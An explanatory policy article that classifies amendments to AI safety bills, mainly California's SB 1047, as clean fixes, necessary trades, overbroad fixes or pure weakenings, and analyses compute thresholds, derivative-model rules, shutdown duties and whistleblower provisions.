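# Telling weakening amendments apart from legitimate fixes to AI bills

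## How AI bills are amended, and what counts as a weakening or a fix

Bills on artificial intelligence (AI) rarely become law as filed. Legislators in California, New York, Colorado, Washington and Brussels have drafted laws that require AI companies to write safety plans, test their systems, report accidents or explain automated decisions, and all of these drafts have been rewritten several times. The people who ask for a change usually say it repairs a flaw, such as a vague definition or an impossible deadline. Those who preferred the old text say the same change guts the bill. Sometimes one side is right, and sometimes a single edit does both.

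### Who can change a bill, and when

The legislator who files a bill, its author, can change it most freely. Authors revise before and after filing, often following talks with companies and advocacy groups, and can do so without a vote. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of a federal AI package on June 4, 2026. It would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), and the two representatives split it up and filed the main safety provisions separately. Early edits can matter a great deal. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (MultiState, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act lost its outside audits before the legislature voted on it, so anyone who starts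 comparing from the text that lawmakers passed will miss that change.

Next, a committee holds a hearing, its staff write an analysis, and its members can make their approval depend on amendments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on June 18, 2024, shows a bill partway through this process. The state Senate had already passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, the text had changed again on June 5, and the committee was proposing its own amendments, which its staff said would "clarify and strengthen" the bill. The bill's author had also promised more work on enforcement and whistleblowers, and the bill was due to go to another committee next.

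The whole chamber votes on floor amendments. On July 1, 2025, the United States Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That amendment deleted text but preserved state protections, so a deletion is not always a weakening. When two chambers pass different versions of a bill, they must agree on one before it can advance.

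An American governor then signs the bill or vetoes it. New York's governor can also negotiate changes to the wording. MultiState explains that, by long custom, the legislature holds a passed bill until the governor requests it, which can delay the decision until the end of the year. The governor may then agree to sign in exchange for *chapter amendments*. These are changes agreed with legislative leaders and the sponsor, which the legislature enacts afterwards in a separate bill. They range from technical adjustments to "significant dilutions". No formal rule forces the legislature to pass the agreed changes, though no legislature has yet tried refusing. Governor Kathy Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any predecessor, on roughly one in seven of the bills that reached her.

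A state legislature can also amend or repeal a law after it is signed, even before it takes effect. In the European Union, the Commission, the EU's executive, proposes changes to a law already in force. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then both adopt the same text.

### The bills

California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from the most expensive AI models. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

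SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed a year later. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it the first state law to require standardized safety and transparency disclosures.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on condition that lawmakers adopt chapter amendments, and she signed those on March 27, 2026. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

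Colorado's SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, dealt with discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with "reservations". Lawmakers moved its start from February to June 30, 2026, but it never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which starts on January 1, 2027.

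The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were set to begin in stages. In May 2026, EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay part of it, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that the amending law had taken effect.

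Obernolte and Trahan introduced the federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. It has not become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

### Five terms that recur in these bills

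A *covered model* is an AI model to which a bill's duties apply. Legislators usually define it by the computing power used in training, the cost of training, or both, because they can measure these before anyone knows what the model can do. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered models made by further training a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same figure of 10^26 and then classifies developers by revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years; for a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. An amendment that changes any of these numbers can release a company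 from its duties without changing the wording of those duties.

A *safety protocol* is a developer's written plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 required it to name specific tests and describe the conditions under which the developer would shut a model down. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act call their version a "framework".

The *standard of care* is the level of caution the law expects of a developer. Colorado's 2024 act imposed a duty of "reasonable care", which the replacement dropped, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. SB 1047 asked for "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an "unreasonable risk". The FRONTIER Act instead has outside reviewers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a risk that would disqualify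 a less useful one.

*Pre-harm enforcement* is the state's power to penalise or stop a developer before any harm has occurred. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047 describes court remedies against a developer in response to harm or to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Without the words about imminent risk, those remedies would be available only after harm had occurred. The FRONTIER Act as introduced gives the Secretary of Commerce a comparable power to issue an order restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and violations carry penalties of up to $10 million per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

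*Preemption* means that federal law overrides state law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In an outline of November 19, 2026, Trahan switched to what she calls "floor preemption", which overrides state laws weaker than the federal one but keeps those that are more protective. How much protection a federal bill provides therefore depends partly on which state laws it leaves in force.

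### The two questions inside the word "weakened"

Whether an amendment fixes a fault in a bill is a separate question from whether it removes protection, and an amendment can do both in the same line. People who say that an amendment weakened a bill often confuse the two questions. A *fault* here is a defect that would keep the law from working as intended, such as a term that nobody can apply, a duty that nobody can meet, a clause that a court would strike down, or a rule that causes the harm it is meant to prevent. *Protection* is what a provision does to make a stated harm less likely or less severe, through a duty, a check or a penalty.

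A clause in a hypothetical AI bill reads, "Before releasing a covered model, a developer shall run the tests listed in section 5 and publish the results in full." The clause has two faults. It cites the wrong section, because the tests are in section 6 and section 5 is about fees. It also requires developers to publish some results that would show a reader how to get the model's help in building a weapon. Four legislators each propose a change.

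| Proposed change | Does it cure a fault? | Does it remove protection? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| "section 5" becomes "section 6" | Yes, the wrong reference | No | Clean fix |
| Add: "except details that would help someone build a weapon, which the developer shall give to the Attorney General" | Yes, the dangerous disclosure | Only public scrutiny of those details | Necessary trade |
| "publish the results in full" becomes "keep the results on file" | Yes, the dangerous disclosure | All public scrutiny, including of harmless results | Overbroad fix |
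| "shall run" becomes "shall, where it considers this useful, run" | No | Yes, testing becomes optional | Pure weakening |

A *clean fix* corrects a real fault and removes no protection. It may well give the developer more to do, since a duty to run tests that do not exist requires nothing until it is fixed. The FRONTIER Act as introduced contains an error that a clean fix could correct. It numbers its definitions (1) to (22), but later sections cite them by letter, so "subsection (l) of section 2" has to mean the twelfth definition, "frontier model". Anyone can work this out by counting along the alphabet, and replacing the letters with numbers would remove no protection.

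A *necessary trade* and an *overbroad fix* both stop the weapon details from getting out, and differ only in how much they give up. The *narrower-fix test* is whether a smaller change would have corrected the same fault. The "keep the results on file" amendment is overbroad because the narrower wording in the row above it corrects the same fault. Any verdict of "necessary" is provisional, since a better drafter may later find a way to correct the fault while giving up less, which would show that the old trade was overbroad all along. Critics who say a fix goes too far have a much stronger case when they can write out the smaller one.

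A *pure weakening* removes protection without fixing a fault. Its sponsor may still offer a reason, such as flexibility or cost, and that reason may persuade a legislator who weighs safety against other goods. But a duty is not faulty merely because it takes money or effort to perform. If that were a fault, every duty would have one, and the first question would always get the same answer.

Some amendments fall outside the four classes because they add protection or only tidy the prose. Legislators also tend to bundle changes, so each change in a bundle has to be classified separately. A package that corrects nine cross-references and makes testing optional still weakens the bill, even though most of its changes are repairs.

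### Votes and costs

A *passage concession* is a change made to win votes or a signature. The term describes why someone made the change, while the four classes describe what the change does, so a concession can belong to any of them. For example, a governor might insist on correcting a typo or on deleting the bill's only important duty.

New York's RAISE Act shows how easily fixes and weakening amendments get mixed up. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Hochul's signing memorandum, in which she said that the act as drafted imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". MultiState describes a bargain in which the governor reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto the bill. Both accounts can be true, and neither settles whether a particular edit fixed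 anything. The veto threat is grounds for suspicion, but a reader still has to check whether the new wording corrects the lack of specificity that Hochul described.

There is a serious case for accepting amendments that remove protection, because a modest law protects people better than a strict bill that a governor vetoes. Such an amendment still weakens the bill, and the case for accepting it depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even after repeated rounds of amendment.

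Burden on industry is also easy to mistake for protection, because many duties that protect people also cost companies money. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, describes Colorado's replacement act as a "lighter-touch regulatory regime". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Both may be right about Colorado, but a lighter burden on companies does not prove that the public has lost protection. If two states require the same safety protocol in different formats, and one agrees to accept the other's form, developers save money and the public loses nothing. A legislature could also raise the burden while lowering the protection, by replacing a short, revealing test with a two-hundred-page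 questionnaire that nobody reads.

### The order of work

The first step in judging an amendment is to compare the old and new wording and list what a developer may now do, or leave undone, that the old wording forbade. The next is to test whether the fault claimed by the amendment's supporters is real, and to find the smallest change that would fix it. If the claimed fault is that a court would strike the provision down, that risk should be weighed separately, because losing a whole clause in court can remove more protection than trimming it beforehand. Enforcement also needs checking, since a duty can be weakened without any change to its wording if the penalty shrinks or the state can act only after people are hurt. When legislators replace an entire bill, a line-by-line comparison no longer works, so analysts need to compare everything the old text would have required with everything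 the new text requires. Finally, analysts should check their own bias, since they probably had a view on AI regulation before opening the bill.

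## Working out what each change lets a developer do

The clearest way to record an amendment's effect is to state what a developer had to do before the amendment and no longer has to do after it. Some amendments instead add a new requirement.

A reviewer starts with both official versions of the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between February and September 2024, ten of them amended, so "the amended bill" could mean any of those ten. Legislatures often publish a new version as a redline, which strikes out the old words and marks the new ones. The reviewer splits the redline into single changes, meaning edits that legislators could have made separately, and writes a pair of statements for each. The reviewer then searches the whole bill for every defined term that changed, because a definition imposes no duty by itself and has an effect only through the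 clauses that use it.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through one round of changes in this way in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024). He called most of them clarifications, one a "Big Fix" and one a "Big Flip" that severely weakened the bill. The wording he quotes matches the June 5, 2024, redline of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), so the older text is the May 16 version.

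Both versions relied on a *limited duty exemption*, which let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that a covered model had no "hazardous capability". A hazardous capability was the ability to help someone cause a catastrophe, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

| Change | Before | Now | Class |
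|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent-performance test deleted | A developer had to comply if its model should match a 2024 model of over 10^26 operations | It need not, if its model used 10^26 operations or fewer | Overbroad fix |
| Cost test added | A developer had to comply above 10^26 operations, at any cost | It need not, if the computing cost $100 million or less | Overbroad fix |
| 25% retraining rule | A developer had to guard against misuse of every later model built on its own | It need not, once someone retrains the model with over 25% of the original computing | Necessary trade |
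| Shutdown limited to named parties' machines | A developer had to be able to shut down copies on the machines of "a person" | It need not reach copies on other people's machines | Clean fix |
| Shutdown exclusion for open licences | A data centre operator had to be able to stop any covered model on its machines | It need not be able to stop copies used under a standard open licence | Overbroad fix |
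| Incident reports limited to controlled copies | A developer had to report incidents it learned of, whoever held the copy | It need not report those affecting copies outside its control | Overbroad fix |
| New comparison point for "hazardous capability" | A developer had to compare its model with having no covered model at all | It may compare its model with having exempt ones | Necessary trade |
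| "Reasonable assurance" | To claim an exemption, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazard | It may claim one with less than practical certainty | Necessary trade |

### The threshold

The May 16 text covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computing that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many operations. The June 5 text dropped the performance test and covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

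Senator Wiener had already announced the cost test at a public event. He did not want to cover startups or people making smaller models, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* (2024). According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* (2024), the worry behind the change was that the old clause would cover more and more small developers as better training methods let smaller models reach the performance that once took 10^26 operations. The old clause was also hard to apply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the time used about a tenth of 10^26 operations, so developers had no 2024 model of the right size to compare theirs with.

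Mowshowitz replies that the exemption already protected small developers, who only had to point out that their model would be less capable than others known to be harmless. This understates the difficulty, because the developer had to make the claim before training the model. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, called this a catch-22 because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

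The fault was real, but a smaller change would have fixed it. The bill could have set $100 million as the starting figure and let a state agency lower it if evidence showed that cheaper models could cause a catastrophe. Two weeks later, the committee proposed something close to this, with amendments that let a new state agency adjust the computing thresholds from 2027, but not the dollar figure. The committee's staff acknowledged that the legislature might have to change that figure if computing became cheaper. Both threshold changes are therefore overbroad fixes.

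The next step is to find every duty in the bill that depends on the term "covered model". A developer whose model falls outside the definition need not write a safety protocol, test for hazardous capabilities, build a way to shut the model down or report incidents. The definition also affects operators of large computing clusters, even those that train no models themselves, because they must identify any customer using enough computing to train a covered model. The redline didn't change the wording of that requirement, but it raised the threshold for a covered model, so operators need to identify fewer customers.

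### Why the "and" matters more each year

The bill applies only if a developer meets both tests, so the harder one to meet sets the real threshold. The 10^26 figure stays fixed while the price of computing changes. Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million at the start, and the price per operation falls by 30% a year. After *t* years, 10^26 operations cost $100 million × 0.7^*t*, and $100 million buys 10^26 ÷ 0.7^*t* operations.

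| Years | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | $49 million | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 3 | $34 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| 5 | $17 million | 5.9 × 10^26 |

In the third year, a developer could use about 2.9 times the bill's stated 10^26 operations without having any duties under it. Under the old text, its duties would have begun at 10^26 operations regardless of price, and at fewer operations if the model performed well enough. The June 5 text also adjusted the dollar threshold for inflation from 2026. Three years of 3% inflation would raise the multiple from 2.9 to about 3.2.

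The starting price is a fair guess for 2024. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) estimates the cost of a training run on the H100, then Nvidia's latest AI chip, assuming that developers get 40% of the chip's top speed, or 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost $69 million at $2 an hour. Adding half again for bugs and failed runs brings the total to $104 million. On the older A100 chip, the same run costs $119 million before any such allowance. A developer could therefore fall above or below the bill's cost threshold depending on which chips it used and whether it counted failed runs. The bill left this calculation to the developer's reasonable assessment.

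It is less certain that prices fall by anything like 30% a year. On Clark's figures, the break-even price is $2.88 per chip-hour. Above that, a training run of 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million, so the cost test exempts nobody. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives a median of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for a group of chips that includes the H100, up from $1.35 two years earlier. At $1.60, the run costs $56 million. But IntuitionLabs checked providers' own price lists in October 2026 and found two offering H100s at $3.99 an hour, which would bring the run to $139 million. A developer's choice of price list could therefore decide whether it has any duties. Rental prices are also an imperfect guide to the cost of training, because a newer chip does more operations per hour and can cost less per operation even when its rent is higher.

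### Would the largest models be covered anyway?

Mowshowitz concedes that the flip might matter little in practice, because the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million to train. Later estimates support him. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost $490 million and took about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is about $98 million per 10^26 operations. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even the lowest of these figures give a total of about $130 million.

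The gap is likely to widen, because the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while a 30% annual fall in prices raises the bill's real threshold only about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That covers far more than one training run, but it shows that $100 million is now a small sum for a leading developer.

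Further down the range, Claude Opus 4 could fall on either side of the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI's estimate, which it labels speculative, is 1.5 × 10^26 operations, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 3.4 × 10^25 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so it fails both the compute test and the cost test. The cost test makes no difference to a model that is already below 10^26 operations. Only the deleted performance test could have covered such a model, so in 2025 that deletion may well have released more developers than the better-known "and" did.

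Mowshowitz also argues that a developer spending $100 million in 2026 would have had an exemption available anyway, since others would already have trained bigger models. This holds only while the bigger models are harmless. The bill gave an easy exemption to a model no more capable than another exempt model, or than an uncovered model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, so a developer could not qualify by pointing to a rival model too dangerous to be exempt. Once the leading models are dangerous, cheaper models that catch up a few years later will be dangerous too, and the cost test frees their developers from every duty. On the 30% assumption, it would take about four and a half years for $100 million to buy as much computing as Grok 4 used, even with no improvement in training methods.

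### Retrained models

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on new data. The bill called a copy or modified version of a model a *derivative model* and left most duties with the original developer. Under the May 16 text, a model counted as derivative unless someone had trained it entirely independently. If company B took company A's model and doubled its training, company A still had to guard against misuse of the result.

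The June 5 text ended company A's responsibility once company B used more than 25% as much computing as A had. If A had used 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. The text also added a new requirement that A give B enough information to work this out. Mowshowitz, who had suggested a similar rule, calls it the Big Fix.

The change removes some protection, because a group that retrains a model to build a weapon will not write a safety protocol, and company A no longer has to take precautions against it. But few such groups could afford a quarter of the computing behind a $100 million model, which costs $25 million at the same prices. The change is a necessary trade, since A cannot be freed from responsibility for other people's models without this loss.

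Company A keeps a great deal of responsibility for retraining below the line. The committee's staff cite leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). OpenAI's guidance is that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour at about 200,000 tokens, roughly one 65-millionth of that total. The committee proposed replacing the 25% rule with a fixed line of 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation used to train a model of 10^26 operations. Its staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against all retraining below that line. The same doubt applies to the 25% rule, which puts the line for a model of that size at 2.5 × 10^25 operations. In August the bill's author added a $10 million spending threshold, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

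### Shutdowns and incident reports

The old shutdown clause covered copies on machines in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Developers who publish their models for anyone to download feared that this meant every copy in the world. Mowshowitz had always read it as covering only the developer's own copies. The wording supports his reading, because every machine is in somebody's possession and the phrase would limit nothing if "a person" meant anyone. The June 5 text named the developer and the operators of computing clusters instead. On the better reading of the old clause, this change resolved a real ambiguity without removing any protection, so it is a clean fix. When an old clause is ambiguous, it helps to write a "before" statement for each reading, because the amendment's class can depend on which reading a court would choose.

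The same edit also excluded from "full shutdown" any covered model that a user had obtained under a licence offered to everyone on the same terms. This matters because cluster operators, too, had to be able to carry out a full shutdown in an emergency. Read literally, the exclusion means that an operator need not be able to stop a customer's copy of a downloadable model, even on machines in the operator's own building. Open-source developers were worried about copies that no one subject to the bill controls, and naming the developer and the operator had already dealt with that worry, so the licence exclusion is an overbroad fix.

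The reporting clause also had a small fault: it required a developer to report incidents affecting "a covered model", which could include a rival's. Changing this to "that covered model" would have fixed it. The amendment went further and limited reports on copies and modified versions to those in the developer's control. Mowshowitz observes that this undermines the safety purpose for downloadable models. The old duty began only when the developer learned of an incident, so it never required anyone to monitor other people's computers. Under the amendment, a developer that learns of a disaster involving a downloaded copy of its model no longer has to report it.

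### Hazard and assurance

Under the May 16 text, a capability counted as hazardous only if it made a catastrophe significantly easier to cause than it would be without any covered model. As the performance test brought more ordinary models under the bill, that comparison would have become absurd, because a new model might look hazardous for offering help already available from dozens of harmless models. The June 5 text changed the comparison to what people could do without a non-exempt covered model, so a developer can now point to exempt models that are already available.

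This change could also lead, in small steps, to a dangerous model being exempt. Each new model might be only slightly more helpful to an attacker than the last exempt one, be exempted itself, and become the standard for the next. Comparing every model with those available on one fixed date would prevent this, but the comparison would become absurd again as the date receded. Unless someone finds better wording, the change is necessary despite this risk.

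The standard for claiming an exemption changed from "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazard to "reasonable assurance" that there is none. A new definition said that reasonable assurance does not mean full or practical certainty. Mowshowitz treats this as a clarification of what the bill already meant. On a stricter reading, the old wording required a developer to rule out a possibility that no test can rule out, especially before training. On that reading, the change gives up some caution to make the exemption usable, which is a necessary trade. The definition also affects the safety protocol, which already had to provide "reasonable assurance" against hazards. The redline did not change that clause, but after June 5 a developer could confidently say that it did not require practical certainty.

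### Mistakes that this step catches

The number of words changed is a poor guide to an amendment's effect. The June 5 redline struck out a twenty-word clause about customers' internet addresses and put nearly the same words back a few lines later, with no practical effect. The future reach of the whole bill, however, came to depend on the word "and".

Summaries leave out conditions. *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* (Andrews, 2024) describes the final SB 1047 as applying to companies that spend $100 million to train a model or $10 million to modify one, but omits that there was also a threshold of 10^26 operations. Careful summaries have gaps too. MultiState reported the change to "hazardous capability" as a clarification that exempt models fall outside the term, and missed the new comparison point. Mowshowitz credits another reader, Charles Foster, with spotting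 it. Even the committee's official analysis quoted the clause without the newly added words.

Reading one clause alone can hide the most important effect. The cost test loosens the duties of even the largest developers, although it appears to matter only to those whose models cost less than $100 million. The bill defined hazard relative to what people could do without a non-exempt covered model. As computing gets cheaper, people can use stronger and stronger uncovered models, so a covered model has to be more dangerous before its capabilities count as hazardous.

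## Testing whether a claimed drafting fault is real and how small a cure it needs

An amendment counts as a fix only if the old text had a fault. American law has two established ways of dealing with faulty text, which Wagoner (2022) compares in the *Minnesota Law Review*. A legislature can pass a *technical correction*, and a court can decline to apply a *scrivener's error*, a mistake made in writing the text down. Both depend on knowing what legislators meant, so they are reliable for typing mistakes but much less so for most of the disputed changes to AI bills.

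### How lawyers recognise a true correction

In 2005, the nonpartisan staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, who analyse tax bills for the US Congress, defined a technical correction as a law that repairs mistakes in an earlier act so that the act fully carries out its "intended policies". Under this test, the existing statute must fail to do what legislators intended, and the change must match that intention. The error can be clerical or substantive, and can involve wrong words or missing ones. In the simplest case, the enacted words conflict with both the document that committee members worked from and the report that accompanied the bill. Both documents predate any reason to argue about the mistake, so they are better evidence of intent than a lobbyist's later account.

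The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation publish no estimate of how a technical correction will affect revenue. The committee explains that the estimate for the original bill already assumed the law would work as intended, so a second estimate would count the same policy twice. Similarly, a true correction to an AI bill gives the public only the protection that supporters thought the bill already provided. But the practice also gives sponsors a reason to call a change "technical", since they then avoid a published estimate of its cost. Gravelle (2021), in *“Technical Corrections” and Other Revisions to the 2017 Tax Revision (P.L. 115-97)*, notes that the term has no formal definition, and that some people expect a technical correction to be uncontroversial and to leave revenue unchanged.

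Courts handle scrivener's errors more cautiously and generally require the mistake to be absolutely clear. They refuse to give legal effect to obvious typos and misstatements, usually together with the absurdity doctrine, which lets a court depart from the literal words when these lead to a result no legislature could have wanted.

SB 1047 contained a real drafting fault. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), set penalties for auditors who violated "paragraph (6)" of the auditing rules. But paragraph (6) required developers to publish the auditor's report, so no auditor could violate it. Paragraph (7) banned auditors from knowingly misrepresenting facts. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by one of the bill's sponsors, the penalties were meant for those misrepresentations. Changing the 6 to a 7 would have been enough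 to fix the fault.

The same text's definition of the derivative models for which a developer stayed responsible probably also contained a mistake, though one that would have been harder to prove. The June version counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The final version also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this made the developer responsible for a copy that someone spent $11 million retraining, but not for one whose safeguards someone stripped out for $1,000. The drafters may have copied the condition from the definition of a covered model, where it made sense because it kept people who did cheap fine-tuning from taking on duties of their own. A clean fix would have defined a derivative as any fine-tuned copy that is not itself a covered model.

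A company's lawyer could reply that legislators wanted to help open-source developers and chose to relieve them of responsibility for cheap modifications. This reply is weak because it does not explain why expensive modifications stayed covered, but it might still stop a court from calling the mistake absolutely clear.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *King v. Burwell* (2015). The 2010 Affordable Care Act gave tax credits to people who bought health insurance through an exchange "established by the State". Many states had left the federal government to set up their exchanges, and opponents argued that people in those states should get no credits. In *The Scrivener's Error*, Doerfler (2016) argues that the wording was probably an error, but not an absolutely clear one. In his view, the law survived only because six justices accepted an implausible reading of the text. He thinks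 courts require too much certainty before they correct a drafting error, since overlooking a real mistake also misreads the law, just as imagining one does.

Intent is even harder to establish while a bill is moving through a legislature. There is no settled policy to restore yet, and the author may want something different in August than in June. Members who vote for the bill may have read only a staff summary and have no view on the disputed clause. Some complaints also concern clauses that did what their author meant. For example, SB 1047's price rule for cloud computing was deliberate, and its critics objected to the policy itself.

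### The narrower-fix test in four steps

The narrower-fix test avoids much of this difficulty because it depends on what the words do in a particular case. Applying it still requires knowing the bill's stated purpose, but not the private intentions of the people who voted for it.

1. State the fault as a concrete case. Name a person, say what that person does, and show that the text gives an absurd result, demands something impossible or regulates something irrelevant to the bill's purpose. "This clause is vague" is not enough without a case that a careful reader could decide either way.
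2. Draft the smallest change that gives a sensible result in that case. A developer must be able to follow the new wording and a court must be able to apply it.
3. Compare the small cure with the actual amendment by running the same case, and a few similar ones, through both.
4. Count the excess. Every case in which the amendment frees a developer and the small cure does not is lost protection.

The second step, finding the smallest cure, requires judgement. A cure that needs five exceptions may be narrower than deleting the clause and still make worse law, because developers will spend their time arguing about the exceptions. The clause may also be faulty even if someone fails to find an awkward case at the first step, because the case may not have occurred to anyone yet.

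### Five complaints about SB 1047

Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, raised all five drafting complaints below in a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23, 2024. Its larger requests concerned enforcement. The last column classifies what legislators did, which was often less than the company wanted.

| Provision | Anthropic's request | Final text | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
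| Assessment before any use | Remove the possible bar on outside testing | Exempts training and evaluation | Clean fix |
| Whistleblower duties of contractors | Remove them all | Keeps the ban on retaliation, drops the paperwork | Overbroad fix, narrowly |
| Uniform pricing | Delete | Deleted | Clean fix for catastrophic risk, overbroad for fair access |
| Catch-all harm | Delete | Kept | No change |
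| Specific tests named before training | Demand less precision | Specific tests recorded before release | Overbroad fix, narrowly |

The June version required a developer to assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe before "using" it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Suppose a developer finished training a model and wanted a biosecurity laboratory to probe it. Read literally, the requirement would have barred the developer from letting the laboratory use the model, and therefore probe it, until someone had assessed it. A court would probably have rejected that reading, but a cautious company lawyer might have followed it, and outsiders would then have done less testing.

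The smallest cure is an exception for testing, and legislators adopted one. The final text exempted purposes "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or to legal compliance from the duty. The word "exclusively" stops a company from using a model to work on its products and calling that an evaluation. The cybersecurity and shutdown duties began before training, so they still applied during the tests. The new wording also made a different duty stricter. The June version banned commercial or public use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, while the final version banned every use outside the exception, which clearly included putting an unreleased model to work internally.

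The whistleblower rules applied to "any contractor or subcontractor" of a developer. Anthropic pointed out that this seemed to include food vendors. On that reading, a firm that served lunch at an AI company would have had to set up its own internal programme for reporting AI dangers and tell its staff about their rights under the bill. The smallest cure for this irrelevant result is to drop those two duties for firms that do not work on the models.

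Legislators dropped them for all contractors. Staff of contractors working on covered models could use the developer's anonymous reporting channel instead. The final text still barred every contractor from silencing or punishing an employee who took a concern to the Attorney General or Labor Commissioner. A caterer could comply with that ban at no cost by not retaliating. Anthropic's remedy would have removed the ban as well. The bill would then not have protected a data labeller who reported a grave danger that broke no law.

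The amendment did leave a gap. A developer could meet its duty to inform staff largely by putting up notices in its own workplaces, where a labeller in a contractor's office might never see them. Legislators could have required contractors that worked on covered models to pass the notice on to their workers. That would have added very little burden, so the amendment was slightly overbroad.

Section 22605 would have required developers and operators of large computing clusters to sell access at uniform, published prices for a given quality and quantity. They could have offered discounts only for public bodies, universities and noncommercial research. A cloud company that wanted to give one start-up cheap computing for its first year would have had to offer the same price to every comparable buyer. These pricing rules would not have made a biological attack less likely. Start-ups and larger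 companies both warned of unintended consequences, according to the sponsor's overview. Legislators deleted the section, and the final text goes from section 22604 to section 22606.

Deleting the price rule was a clean fix as far as catastrophic risk was concerned. But the bill's opening findings also declared that the state should help make computing accessible to start-ups and academic researchers, and that declaration stayed in the final text. The price rule was relevant to this second purpose. Its fault was that it blocked discounts that would have helped, and letting sellers offer discounts to small firms would have cured this. Once the rule was deleted, nothing in the bill stopped a cloud provider from charging start-ups more than its favoured partners, although ordinary competition law still applied. Whether an amendment counts as a fix or a weakening can therefore depend on which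 of the bill's purposes it is judged against.

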